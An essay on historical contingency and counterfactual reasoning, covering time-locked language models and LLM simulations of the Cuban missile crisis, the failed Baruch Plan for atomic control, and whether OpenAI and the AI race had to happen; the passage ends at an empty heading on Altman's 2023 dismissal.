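In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) built a test of 866 questions from 187 English-language texts published between 1831 and 1930. The answer might be a sentence missing from a book, or what an Indian historian of the 1920s would have said about British education policy.

Underwood and colleagues compared the probability each model assigned to the real answer with the probabilities it assigned to wrong or anachronistic ones. talkie did best on this measure, but they judged that no model yet scored well enough to support research into how likely a statement was in a given period and setting. They also scored answers that the models wrote themselves. On the tasks that required writing as someone from the period, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 71.7 and GPT-6 Astra 71.4, while talkie scored 32.9. Real period answers averaged about 90 on the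 same scale.

Even the best models exaggerated the differences between past and present, for instance by making female characters too pious. A larger problem for judging contingency is that the models that write best about the past also contain information about how it turned out. talkie and TypewriterLM contain much less information about later events, but they also contain less about their own period and are worse at interpreting it. For now, a time-locked model is more useful for finding options and assumptions a historian might have missed than for estimating probabilities. The historian would then have to check each suggestion against a real document.

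Talking to such a model can nevertheless change what people believe about the past. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 240 people in the United States and Britain to interact with either talkie or a modern model, GPT-5.5. Participants predicted how their model would judge moral questions, such as whether a married woman should take a paid job if her husband could support her. Before and after the interaction, they rated on a seven-point scale how much people value being kind, honest and good today, and how much people valued these things about a hundred years ago.

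The average rating for people a hundred years ago fell from 5.49 to 4.66 among participants who used talkie, but only from 5.54 to 5.39 among those who used the modern model. Ratings of people today did not change significantly in either group. Participants who used talkie no longer thought, on average, that morality had declined.

The experiment measured living people's beliefs, so it doesn't show how moral people were in 1930 or whether anything could have happened differently. Yakura and colleagues also point out that the two models differ in style and ability as well as cutoff date, so the cutoff alone may not explain the effect. A similar experiment could test whether talking to a time-locked model reduces hindsight bias. Participants would need to judge the chances of several outcomes, and the researchers would compare their answers with those of people who didn't know what had happened.

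### Rerunning the missile crisis with a harder Kennedy

*From Script to Stage* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used language models to simulate the thirteen days of the Cuban missile crisis, with models playing the American and Soviet sides. One model wrote a script that set out the conditions and storyline, and others checked it and supervised the performance. The first simulation ended in a peaceful settlement with continuing tension, much as the real crisis did.

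They then made Kennedy take a hard line throughout. In this simulation, small clashes broke out between American and Soviet forces on 23 and 24 October, and the crisis ended in limited conflict but not full-scale war.

The result followed from assumptions already in the script, so it is not evidence that peace depended on Kennedy's restraint. The script gave each leader numerical scores for hostility and willingness to take risks, along with figures for military strength and pressure at home. In the peaceful simulation, the chance of war rose briefly when the script introduced scheduled events. The supervising model could also add a "correction event" if the story moved too far from the planned storyline, so an outcome that seems robust may be one that the supervising model kept restoring.

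The models' training data also almost certainly included accounts of the real crisis, so a peaceful ending may reflect recall of the outcome rather than a grasp of its causes. In a separate test, Guo and colleagues removed the leaders' simulated emotions and specialist knowledge, and the similarity between the simulated and historical decisions fell from 72.5 to 63.2. When they removed almost everything except the leaders' identities, it fell to 42.1. So the match with history depended heavily on how the researchers had built the characters.

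Counting many simulations does not solve the problem. When the researchers ran all 243 combinations of settings for five factors, about 20% ended in a local or total war. In a selection of 27 combinations, about 26% did. These percentages would estimate the real chance of war only if each combination had been equally likely in October 1962 and the models had responded to it as the two governments would have.

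Making Kennedy permanently hardline is also a larger change than the minimal-rewrite rule calls for, since such a Kennedy, like Nixon, might never have faced the same crisis. And the simulation can't show whether the real Kennedy might have taken a hard line, because we have to judge that from the records of what he thought.

Simulations are more useful for finding out which assumptions matter. A historian could keep Kennedy the same and gradually raise Khrushchev's willingness to take risks, then repeat the simulation with different models and no correction events. If the ending changed at a moderate level of risk-taking in every version, the historian would know to search Soviet records for evidence of how much risk Khrushchev was prepared to accept.

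## The Baruch Plan: could atomic energy have been put under international control?

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up if an international authority took control of atomic energy everywhere. The Soviet Union rejected the plan and tested its own bomb three years later. James Chace suggested in *Sharing the Atom Bomb* (1996) that the Cold War might never have happened if Dean Acheson, the American official behind the first version of the plan, had succeeded. In *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), Zaidi and Dafoe, who studied the case for lessons about governing technologies such as AI, instead call the failure overdetermined. Historians can test these claims against surviving papers from both governments, which show what each side considered.

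### From the Acheson-Lilienthal report to the Soviet bomb

Stalin agreed in December 1945 to a United Nations commission on atomic energy, and the General Assembly created it on 24 January 1946. Secretary of State James Byrnes appointed a committee under his deputy, Acheson, to prepare an American position. Its consultants, who included the public administrator David Lilienthal and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, finished the Acheson-Lilienthal report in March.

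The consultants did not think inspection alone could stop governments from secretly making bombs. They proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant capable of making material for a bomb. Governments could still run safer facilities, such as power stations, under licence. Williams (2005) explains in *The Quick and the Dead* that this monopoly would have simplified verification, because a government with its own enrichment plant would be breaking the rules whatever it used the plant for. The authority would also spread its plants among several countries, so that if the system collapsed and each government seized the plants on its territory, none would gain a great lead.

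The United States would hand over its bombs, materials and plants in stages, and could keep making bombs until the authority existed. The consultants also placed much hope in "denaturing", or adding another isotope to reactor fuel so that the fuel could produce power but not readily explode. Other scientists soon objected, correctly, that this was impractical.

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report. He added swift and certain punishment for violators and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape it. He also wanted a survey of Soviet resources as the first step, and he left more of the mining to private companies. Zaidi and Dafoe consider all these changes important, while OSTI, the US Energy Department's Office of Scientific and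 Technical Information, considers only the enforcement change major.

Baruch presented his plan on 14 June 1946. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that all countries ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of a treaty taking effect. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would remain. The Americans wanted controls in place before they disarmed, while the Soviets wanted disarmament first.

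On 31 December the commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. (Zaidi and Dafoe place this vote in the Security Council, but the Council had eleven members and the commission had twelve.) Because the Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Council, its abstention amounted to a refusal. The Soviet Union first tested an atomic bomb in August 1949.

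### Which failure needs explaining

Success for international control could mean any of three outcomes. The first is that the United States and the Soviet Union adopted the Baruch Plan itself by the end of 1946. The second is workable control, meaning an agreement on any terms that was in force by August 1949 and could detect secret bomb-making in either country. The third is that the two countries avoided an arms race, which we can take to mean that both arsenals stayed small until 1959. In fact, their combined stock of bombs grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 100 in 1949 and more than 10,000 by 1959.

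One of these outcomes could have happened without the others. The two governments could have adopted the Baruch Plan and then cheated, or they could have agreed on a different plan that worked. Control that worked until 1952 and then collapsed would only have delayed the arms race. The powers could also have avoided a race without any agreement if, as some American officials expected, the Soviet Union had been unable to find enough good uranium.

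### What the Soviet documents show

Stalin took an interest in the bomb long before the Americans proposed international control. In September 1942 the State Committee of Defence told Soviet scientists to resume research on nuclear fission and report on whether a uranium bomb was possible (*On the Organization of Work on Uranium*, 1942). According to the Wilson Center Digital Archive, intelligence about the British and American project helped persuade Stalin to begin a small weapons programme by early 1943.

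The programme became much larger after Hiroshima. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after the bombing, the State Defense Committee (1945), chaired by Stalin, set up a special committee under Lavrenty Beria to develop and produce an atomic bomb. The physicist Igor Kurchatov met Stalin on 25 January 1946, the day after the United Nations created its commission. Kurchatov recorded in *Notes on the discussion between I.V. Kurchatov and Stalin* (1946) that Stalin wanted the work done quickly and "on a Russian scale", without looking for cheap methods.

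On 21 June 1946, a week after Baruch's speech, the USSR Council of Ministers set deadlines for the first tests in *Resolution No. 1286-525* (1946). A plutonium bomb was to be ready for testing on the ground by January 1948 and a uranium bomb by June 1948. The resolution even specified carpets for the new design bureau, and it drew vehicles from a reserve created by an order of 23 March. Much of the planning must therefore have been done before Baruch spoke.

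These dates show that Baruch's terms did not cause the Soviet programme. They are much weaker evidence about whether Stalin would have given it up for a better offer, because a leader willing to bargain might also have wanted a programme to bargain with. The United States itself kept making bombs while it negotiated. Suppose there was an 80% chance that a Stalin willing to give up the bomb for the right offer would have ordered a crash programme after Hiroshima, and that a Stalin determined to have the bomb would certainly have done so. The likelihood ratio is then only 1.25, so if we start with a 50% probability that he was determined to have it, the order raises that to 56%.

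Some cables from November 1946 are the most relevant evidence on whether control was possible, because they show what Stalin privately told his negotiator, the foreign minister Vyacheslav Molotov, about inspection. On 7 November Molotov reported that the Americans were criticising the Soviet proposals for leaving out international control, and he suggested calling for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system. Stalin (1946) replied on 9 November, in *Telegram of the President of the Council of Ministers of the USSR*, that control of the ban on atomic weapons could and should be permanent. He wanted control of other arms reductions to end once countries had made them, because continuing it after that would be "not favourable for us". Later that month Stalin (1946) approved a fuller version with separate control commissions for the atomic ban and the other arms reductions.

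The cables count against the view that Stalin rejected all inspection on principle, but they don't show that he was ready to stop building the bomb. In October a scientific adviser, Dmitry Skobeltsyn, had warned that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to oppose any verification. Molotov may have wanted only to make that position look better. The Soviet Union would also have kept its veto over bodies that answered to the Security Council. In the same telegram, Stalin (1946) told Molotov to keep the instructions on using the veto internal and to stress in speeches that the Soviet Union had never misused it.

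If Stalin had been seriously considering a trade, we would expect to find some discussion of what he wanted in return or which sites inspectors could visit. The cables described in historian David Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* (Wilson Center, 2020) are about wording and tactics instead. Holloway concludes that Stalin and Molotov followed the talks closely, but that this does not mean they thought an agreement was possible or desirable. The lack of such discussion in these cables is only moderate evidence that Stalin was not seriously considering a trade, because historians may yet find other papers.

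Holloway also quotes Gromyko, who said he was certain Stalin would not have given up his bomb. Gromyko was well placed to know, but he was speaking forty years later. He added that Stalin understood Truman would not give up atomic weapons either, so Stalin's refusal may have depended partly on what he expected of the Americans.

### Niels Bohr's appeal of 1944

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr met Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt in August. He urged them to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and begin talks on control, since he saw no other way to prevent an arms race. Neither leader came close to accepting the proposal. Bohr thought he had made an impression on Roosevelt, but Roosevelt mainly wondered whether Bohr was a security risk. Churchill already feared what he called "the threat from the east", according to OSTI, and wanted Britain and the United States to work together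 against it. In September the two leaders agreed in writing to keep the project secret rather than reveal it for the sake of an international agreement.

Others in Washington were more sympathetic. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime science, advised at the end of September that the United States share scientific information and that an international body carry out inspections. A historian who wanted to make the alternative plausible while changing as little history as possible might imagine that they had persuaded Roosevelt earlier that month, before he met Churchill. Imagining that Roosevelt lived past April 1945 would probably not help. The historians Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko think Truman was at first more inclined to cooperate with the Soviet Union than Roosevelt had been at the end of his life.

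Stalin already knew about the project from his spies, so he would have learned little from the news, although he might have trusted his allies more if they had chosen to share it. His own programme was still small, and Hiroshima had not yet shown what the bomb could do, so he would have had less to give up than in 1946. But confirmation that the Americans expected to succeed might also have led him to expand his programme a year earlier.

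Stalin would most probably have welcomed the information, agreed to talk and continued his research. Bohr had said nothing specific about inspection, stages or existing plants, so negotiators would still have faced the problems that divided them in 1946. It is much harder to judge what Stalin would have done after Hiroshima if his allies had told him about the bomb beforehand, because that depends on how far he would have believed them.

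### Henry Stimson's proposal of September 1945

Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, changed his mind about the bomb several times. In July 1945 he wanted the Soviet Union to liberalise its government before the United States cooperated with it on atomic energy. By September he had given up this condition as hopeless and proposed a direct approach to Moscow. He warned that otherwise the Soviets would begin "a secret armament race of a rather desperate character" (quoted by OSTI). Under his proposal, the Soviet Union would promise not to develop the bomb, and in return the Americans and British would share the peaceful uses of atomic energy and promise not to use the bomb themselves.

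Truman's cabinet discussed the proposal on 21 September, so it was a real option. Its prospects were uncertain, because Stimson was about to retire and had explained it so poorly that some of those present thought he wanted to give the Soviets the bomb. Byrnes, who would have conducted the talks, hoped the American monopoly would give him leverage. When it did not, he changed his mind, and in December he took a plan to Moscow for introducing control in stages.

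If the cabinet had backed Stimson, the United States would have approached Moscow about three months sooner, and the main powers would have held the talks among themselves instead of at the United Nations. Oppenheimer later criticised the government for failing to engage the Soviet leaders directly at the highest level, according to Summerscales in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, a history from the Los Alamos laboratory.

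The earlier date would probably have made little difference, because Stalin had ordered his crash programme three weeks before Stimson wrote his memorandum. The secret race Stimson wanted to prevent had already begun. Stimson's proposal also had no provision for inspection or punishment. Stalin could have signed it, collected the scientific information and kept working in secret, and he probably would have. The agreement would not have brought atomic weapons under workable control.

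### The original report without Baruch's changes

This alternative requires only that Truman appoint someone other than Baruch in March 1946. Truman soon regretted his choice, and the original report was ready for someone else to present. But he had chosen Baruch because conservatives in Congress would accept him. In late 1945, Byrnes had left some powerful members of Congress out of his atomic diplomacy, and they had undermined it. They might have forced similar conditions on any other negotiator, which makes Congress a backup cause of the harsher terms.

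Summerscales writes that the Soviets were cautiously interested in the original report, but gives no source. Without Baruch's changes, the two sides would at least not have spent months arguing about the veto. But the veto probably mattered little, because a Soviet veto could not have stopped other countries from responding to a violation. As Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace pointed out in September 1946, if a country broke the treaty, the others would be free to respond as they wished and could even declare war.

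The more serious obstacle was the presence of foreign officials on Soviet territory. Inspectors with enough access to reassure the Americans would also have learned where the Soviet Union's important factories and defences were, and the United States had the bombers to attack them. The original report's plan would have made this worse in one respect, because the authority would have owned mines and run plants inside the country. Stalin opposed foreign missions there. In the summer of 1946, according to the Greymouth Evening Star's *Atomic Energy* (1946), Gromyko said the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection and that no inspection could guarantee peace.

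The order of the stages was also a problem. Wallace compared the talks to a card game in which the Soviets held only two cards: the Americans didn't know how far Soviet science had progressed or what uranium the Soviets had. Baruch wanted to see both cards before the United States decided whether to keep playing. A more generous negotiator could have given the Soviets something in return at each stage. But any authority controlling uranium would have had to learn early where it was, while the United States still had its bombs.

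Stalin would therefore probably have bargained longer over the original report but still refused its main provision, international ownership. The two sides might have settled on a ban with limited inspection, which would have been easier to agree on but less able to detect a hidden plant.

### An offer to stop making bombs

Stimson's memorandum of September 1945 proposed a version of this idea, in which the United States would stop making and improving bombs if Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to do the same. By 1946 a halt had much less official support. The Acheson-Lilienthal report would have let production continue until the new authority existed, and Zaidi and Dafoe mention no earlier halt in their summaries of the other American plans.

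Many officials wanted the bomb to deter a Soviet attack on Europe, where American forces had shrunk greatly since the war. They also expected the American monopoly to last a long time. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, usually said the Soviets would need twenty years, whereas Bush and Conant had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four. According to Williams, Baruch believed that "America can get what it wants if she insists on it".

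Most officials did not know how few bombs the United States had. In January 1946 one group of military planners assumed there were 196, when the real number was about seven. Truman was visibly shocked in 1947 when Lilienthal told him how small the stock was. A halt would have kept the United States from making most of the bombs it was about to make, and an accurate count might have made Truman even less willing to agree to one.

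Stalin could not have checked whether the Americans had stopped. If they had, he would have gained time to catch up without giving anything in return. A mutual halt would have required him to reveal his own programme and let foreigners inspect it, which was also the main obstacle to the original report. He would most likely have praised the offer in public and kept to his June timetable. American restraint might still have slowed the growth of the two arsenals, at least until the Soviet test.

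### How historians explain the failure

Historians including Larry Gerber and Barton Bernstein stress the American terms. The terms were one-sided in their timing, and Baruch's team made little effort to compromise. Bernstein notes that American scientists worked far harder in 1946 to win civilian control of atomic energy at home than to analyse their government's plans for international control, so few people who understood the subject were pressing for better terms.

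Holloway emphasises Stalin's commitment to a Soviet bomb and his wish to deprive the United States of any political advantage from its monopoly. Craig and Radchenko, in *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War*, place more weight on distrust between the two powers. Whichever side moved first would have had to trust the other to follow, and events in early 1946 gave both less reason for trust. In February the American public learned of Soviet atomic spies, and in March the Soviet Union missed a deadline to withdraw its troops from Iran.

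Zaidi and Dafoe accept much of this but add that American support for control was broad but not firm. Some officials backed it because it was popular, or because they expected they could blame the Soviets when it failed. Byrnes set up Acheson's committee partly to keep atomic diplomacy inside his department.

| Historians | Main obstacle | What would help to test the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Gerber, Bernstein | American terms | Soviet papers on which terms Stalin might have accepted |
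| Holloway | Stalin's determination to have the bomb | Signs that he would have continued even if the Americans had disarmed |
| Craig and Radchenko | Mutual distrust | A sequence of steps that would have protected both sides throughout |
| Zaidi and Dafoe | Several obstacles, including weak American support | Evidence that the talks would have failed even with one obstacle removed |

A historian can accept Bernstein's criticism of the American terms and still agree with Holloway about Stalin. On that view, the terms were contingent, since Truman could have sent another negotiator, but the talks would have failed under different terms too.

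Zaidi and Dafoe claim that the plan's failure was overdetermined. They list strategic obstacles, weak support in both countries, growing tension and confused policymaking, but they also say that these factors were interrelated. If distrust produced most of the others, the list does not show that the failure had many independent causes. Even then, a quick remedy was unlikely, because no single decision in 1946 could have removed the distrust.

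They conclude that only radically different circumstances could have led to control. Yet one of their examples is the historian Vladislav Zubok's speculation that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating. The death of a man in his sixties would have been a small change, but the supposed result is doubtful because two likely successors, Beria and Georgy Malenkov, sat on the committee that was building the bomb.

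### How likely each outcome was

The figures below are illustrative. They assume that after Hiroshima the United States made the most attractive offer that Truman could realistically have approved.

| | Sceptical | Middle | Hopeful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalin accepts effective inspection | 2% | 10% | 40% |
| If he accepts, the agreement takes effect and works | 30% | 40% | 60% |
| Workable control by August 1949 | 0.6% | 4% | 24% |
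| If control works, it lasts until 1959 | 30% | 40% | 60% |
| The powers avoid an arms race by this route | 0.2% | 1.6% | 14% |

The Baruch Plan itself was very unlikely to be adopted, and this is the firmest of the three verdicts. The table leaves this verdict out because it concerns the terms Baruch actually offered. He would not bargain over the veto, and the Soviet papers contain no sign that Stalin considered accepting. Even someone who prefers the table's hopeful column has little reason to put the chance above a few per cent.

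We have moderate confidence that workable control was unlikely. The estimate depends most on what Stalin would have accepted. If we raise the probability of his acceptance from 10% to 40% and keep the rest of the middle column the same, the chance of workable control rises from 4% to 16%. If we also assume that failure was certain under the actual terms, these percentages are also the probability that those terms were necessary for the failure. That probability would exceed 50% only if the first two rows of the table multiplied to more than 50%, for instance if both were above 71%. Nothing in the November cables supports so high a figure for Stalin. Bohr's proposal deserves a wider range because it came before the crash programme, but Roosevelt was also less likely to adopt it.

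An arms race of some kind was very hard to avoid. Even in the hopeful column, the chance of preventing one through control is only 14%, and adding a few percentage points for other routes, such as a shortage of Soviet uranium, would not change that conclusion. The date and size of the race were more contingent. An agreement that held for three years, or a long American halt, could have left both countries with far fewer than 10,000 bombs in 1959, even if each had eventually built an arsenal.

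## Whether the leading AI laboratories had to be founded

Private companies now compete to build the most capable AI systems, and historians can ask whether this race was contingent, as they do of the arms race after 1945. Three laboratories dominate the debate: DeepMind, a British company that Google bought; OpenAI, which Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded in 2015; and Anthropic, which seven former OpenAI leaders founded. OpenAI is the best documented, because Musk sued it in 2024 and the case put private emails, diary notes and sworn testimony on record.

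OpenAI's founding may have mattered to four separate outcomes: that this particular laboratory existed, that DeepMind had a well-funded rival by 2020, that a language model as capable as OpenAI's GPT-3 existed by mid-2020, and that companies began to race in public after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022.

### The founding in 2015

On 25 May 2015 Altman, who ran the startup investor Y Combinator, emailed Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Musk replied that the idea was "probably worth a conversation", according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

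In November Musk objected that a commitment of $100 million would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending. He proposed announcing $1 billion and promised to cover whatever other donors did not provide. On 11 December, the day of the announcement, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to OpenAI's recruits. Musk asked whether Ilya Sutskever, a leading Google researcher, had given a firm yes. Altman confirmed that he had, little more than an hour before the announcement was due.

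"If Musk had refused" is a good antecedent because his first reply committed him to nothing. It changes only his answer to one email and leaves Google, the available chips and the published research as they were. Altman had other donors in mind, but they would have struggled to replace Musk, who complained in 2017 that he had provided 70% of the cash and had courted Bill Gates without success. Without Musk, Altman could probably have started something smaller, which might not have attracted Sutskever. The actual laboratory was therefore contingent on Musk's choice.

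### The dispute over money and control

By mid-2017 OpenAI's founders thought they needed far more computing power. In emails that OpenAI (2024) published, Sutskever proposed going from 600 graphics processors to 5,000. He estimated that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people across most tasks, might take up to $10 billion of hardware. Brockman reported in July that Musk thought a non-profit had been right early on but might no longer be, and said that he and Sutskever agreed.

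They could not agree on who would control a for-profit company. In September Musk asked for a majority of the shares and initial control of the board, though he expected that control to shrink quickly as the board grew. On 20 September Brockman and Sutskever wrote that, while considering a final commitment the day before, they had realised the terms could give Musk "unilateral absolute control" of AGI. Nine minutes later Musk ended the talks and said he would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to staying.

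This email is strong evidence that the choice was open. Its writers did not know how OpenAI would turn out, and they admitted that the prospect of making money had kept them from pressing the question of control. If they had signed on 19 September, Musk would have controlled a for-profit OpenAI, at least at first.

Musk then proposed making OpenAI part of Tesla, his car company. In his diary on 6 November 2017, Brockman ranked three other options: a for-profit company with a public purpose and suitable controls, a well-funded non-profit, and leaving to start something of their own. A merger was therefore unlikely, because the researchers it was meant to bring to Tesla might have left.

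Musk's lawyers used the same notes to argue that Brockman had deceived him. Brockman had written that he could not claim to be committed to the non-profit, because that would turn out to be a lie if they switched to a for-profit three months later. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) prints longer extracts and argues that Brockman was explaining why they should not make Musk that promise. The longer text supports this reading. But Brockman also wrote that Musk could "correctly" say they had not been honest with him about still wanting a for-profit without him.

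Musk left in February 2018 after telling the others that OpenAI was certain to fail against Google. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary that capped investors' returns, and Microsoft invested $1 billion. In October 2025 the subsidiary became a public benefit corporation, and the non-profit kept about 26% of it, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*.

OpenAI would have struggled to keep up with Google without private investment. Musk wrote in December 2018 that it needed billions of dollars a year, and Brockman had found investors much keener than donors. Both men wrote this years before the lawsuit, so their agreement is better evidence than what either side argued in court. OpenAI could still have chosen to remain a small non-profit and fall behind. The cap on returns and the division of control were more contingent than the need for investors.

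### The verdict and the witnesses

On 18 May 2026 a nine-person advisory jury found that Musk had filed his claims too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding and dismissed the claims (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The jury did not rule on the merits, and Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026).

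The court therefore never decided whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust, which would have bound OpenAI to use them for a set purpose, or whether OpenAI had breached such a trust. The judge had earlier called the existence of a trust "a toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. It is also unsettled whether donors can sue over such a conversion. Historians would have learned little about contingency from a ruling on these points, because people can break a promise whether or not they had a realistic alternative.

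The main witnesses had a great deal at stake. Musk owned a competitor, xAI, and Altman was defending his job. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reports that Brockman testified his share of OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion. OpenAI chose which emails and diary passages to publish in its own posts.

Statements that hurt the speaker's case deserve more weight. Altman called Musk a "critical contributor" while defending himself against Musk's accusations (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). In his email of November 2015, Musk preferred an ordinary company with a parallel non-profit, which weakens his claim that OpenAI betrayed a shared plan. Altman also testified that no single person should control AGI. This was convenient to say in 2026, but according to the email of September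 2017, he had stood his ground on control.

### Whether DeepMind would have had a rival anyway

If any well-funded laboratory counts as a rival, DeepMind already had one in Facebook's AI laboratory, and would have had one even if OpenAI had never been founded. In July 2017, Sutskever estimated that Facebook's laboratory had 15,000 to 20,000 graphics processors, at least 25 times as many as OpenAI.

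An independent company set on building AGI is a narrower outcome with weaker backup causes. If Musk had refused, Altman might have found other backers. Musk might have started a project at Tesla, as he said he would in 2018, or other researchers might have left Google. If these had chances of 40%, 30% and 20% and were independent, the chance of at least one would be 66%. But they were not fully independent, because Altman and Musk both worried about what Google would do with AGI. If each chance would have been only 10% without that worry, the chance of at least one would fall to 27%.

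Anthropic does not belong on this list of backups. Its founders came from OpenAI, so without OpenAI they might never have worked together.

### When language models grew

GPT-3, which OpenAI published in May 2020, showed how much a language model could improve just by being larger. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* traced how quickly others matched it.

| Model | Developer | Date | Time after GPT-3 | Estimated cost of computing, including trials |
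|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | – | $49 million |
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2020 | 7 months | Not given |
| OPT-175B | Meta | May 2022 | 23 months | $6 million |

Gopher was a better model than GPT-3, and OPT-175B was a deliberate copy of about equal quality. OpenAI may still have brought large models forward by more than the seven-month gap suggests. DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and computing power, but according to Rethink Priorities they lacked the insight that such models were so useful and that the gains from size were so predictable. Publicity about GPT-3 did more than anything else to speed up its successors. A quick replication may show only how fast people can follow a lead, as with Hancock's work on rubber after he had analysed Goodyear's sample.

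Rethink Priorities also estimated that another group would have taken six months, with a 90% range of 1 to 18 months, if OpenAI had not published its papers on GPT-3 and on how performance improves with size. This estimate is a judgement, and it assumes OpenAI's earlier work still happened. If Musk had refused in 2015, rivals might also have lacked the example of GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, and the delay could have been longer.

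Google's own work limits how long OpenAI's absence would have delayed a model as capable as GPT-3. A Google engineer, Daniel De Freitas, started a chatbot called Meena around 2018, and Google described it in a paper in 2020. Google researchers had also helped develop the transformer, the design behind GPT-3. The timing of such a model was therefore probably contingent on OpenAI. Without OpenAI, it probably would not have existed by mid-2020, but it probably would have by the end of 2023.

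A later discovery might also have stayed private for longer. DeepMind described Gopher in *Scaling Language Models* (2021) a year after producing it, and Rethink Priorities thinks DeepMind waited partly to delay wide access to a powerful model.

### The race after ChatGPT

If the leading laboratories had not been founded, Google would have been much more likely to develop the technology than to release it to the public. The developers of its chatbot Meena wanted to let outsiders use it, but Google's leaders refused over safety and fairness concerns, according to Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*. Google considered releasing Meena's successor, LaMDA, in May 2022 and again decided against it. Much of this account comes from former employees, some of whom had left in frustration, but a Google spokesman confirmed that reviews had barred a wider release.

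Search Engine Land reports that Google declared a "code red" after ChatGPT appeared. Google announced its chatbot Bard on 6 February 2023, a day before Microsoft presented a search engine built on OpenAI's technology. Google said it wanted testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect, because there was so much excitement. This is good evidence that ChatGPT changed the timing of Google's decision.

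At least one other company brought chatbots to the public without depending on ChatGPT. De Freitas and his colleague Noam Shazeer left Google in late 2021 and founded Character Technologies, which released role-playing chatbots to the public in 2022. Nothing suggests that the company alarmed Google as ChatGPT did. Without ChatGPT, the race would probably have started later and perhaps with a different leader. A delay of many years seems less likely, since several companies had the technology and their staff could leave with the knowledge.

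### The influence of the AI safety community

Long before ChatGPT, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned that advanced AI could threaten humanity. Some critics now argue that they and their allies brought about the danger they feared, because their warnings persuaded ambitious people that AGI was possible and important, and so helped launch DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that shared these concerns, gave OpenAI $30 million and received a seat on its board. People with the same concerns also went to work at OpenAI, and one participant in the debate guesses that their work brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years.

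OpenAI's documents confirm that the ideas reached its founders. In June 2015 Altman wrote that safety should be "a first-class requirement", and in 2017 Sutskever described the mission as reducing existential risk by building "friendly AGI". Amodei and his sister Daniela left OpenAI in 2020 partly over how to handle the technology's risks.

Others reply that the prospect of profit would have attracted rivals anyway, and that founders without these concerns would have found another noble reason, such as breaking Google's monopoly. Altman's first email to Musk supports both sides. He had wondered whether anyone could stop AI, which suggests that he feared it, but the reason he gave for acting was that someone other than Google should develop it first. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to run Open Philanthropy, accepted that OpenAI had helped speed up progress, but guessed that, without OpenAI, the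 company in its place would have cared less about the risks.

The two sides are partly discussing different outcomes. OpenAI and Anthropic may not have taken the form they did without the community's ideas, even if those ideas made little difference to whether large companies eventually competed over AI. The claim that the ideas brought AI forward by several years is true only if every other group that could have done the same work was years behind. The GPT-3 record makes that doubtful for the growth of language models after 2018. DeepMind's founding is harder to judge, because no lawsuit has made its early documents public in the same way.

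"The AI safety community" is also too broad to be a good antecedent, because it never made a single decision. The $30 million grant to OpenAI is easier to assess. OpenAI had other donors, so the money alone probably changed little, but the board seat and the people who joined may have mattered more.

### Manheim's "quiet AGI" scenario

The researcher David Manheim thinks the critics forget what else would have been different. In his scenario, Yudkowsky never speaks to Bostrom, Altman or DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, and the scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell never become worried about AI. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic do not exist. Google, Microsoft and Chinese companies still build language models, but treat them as office software, and the public learns of them only in 2025. Once companies notice that larger models work better, progress speeds up and roughly catches up with our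 world, but with much less attention to safety.

Manheim says that the story is not evidence. Its main weakness by the published criteria is the antecedent, because silencing Yudkowsky would not explain why Hinton and Russell stayed calm. The scenario therefore needs several separate changes over many years, which makes it a miracle counterfactual in Fearon's sense.

The story also relies on a change that has little to do with AI safety. During the pandemic, ASML, the only maker of the machines needed for the most advanced chips, licenses its technology to other firms. Chips are therefore plentiful when companies finally want them, which helps produce the rapid catch-up. It is at least as plausible that, with less early investment in AI, chipmakers would build fewer factories and a late start would lead to slow progress. The story as a whole is also unlikely, like any detailed scenario with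 many steps.

The scenario does better on two other criteria. Manheim considers what else the change would have removed, noting that a world without the safety community would lose the community's caution as well as its contribution to speed. He also explains how later events could have brought large models back. His scenario is a fair challenge to the assumption that a slower start would have been safer, but it can't show that a slower start would have been more dangerous.

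### The dismissal of Altman in November 2023

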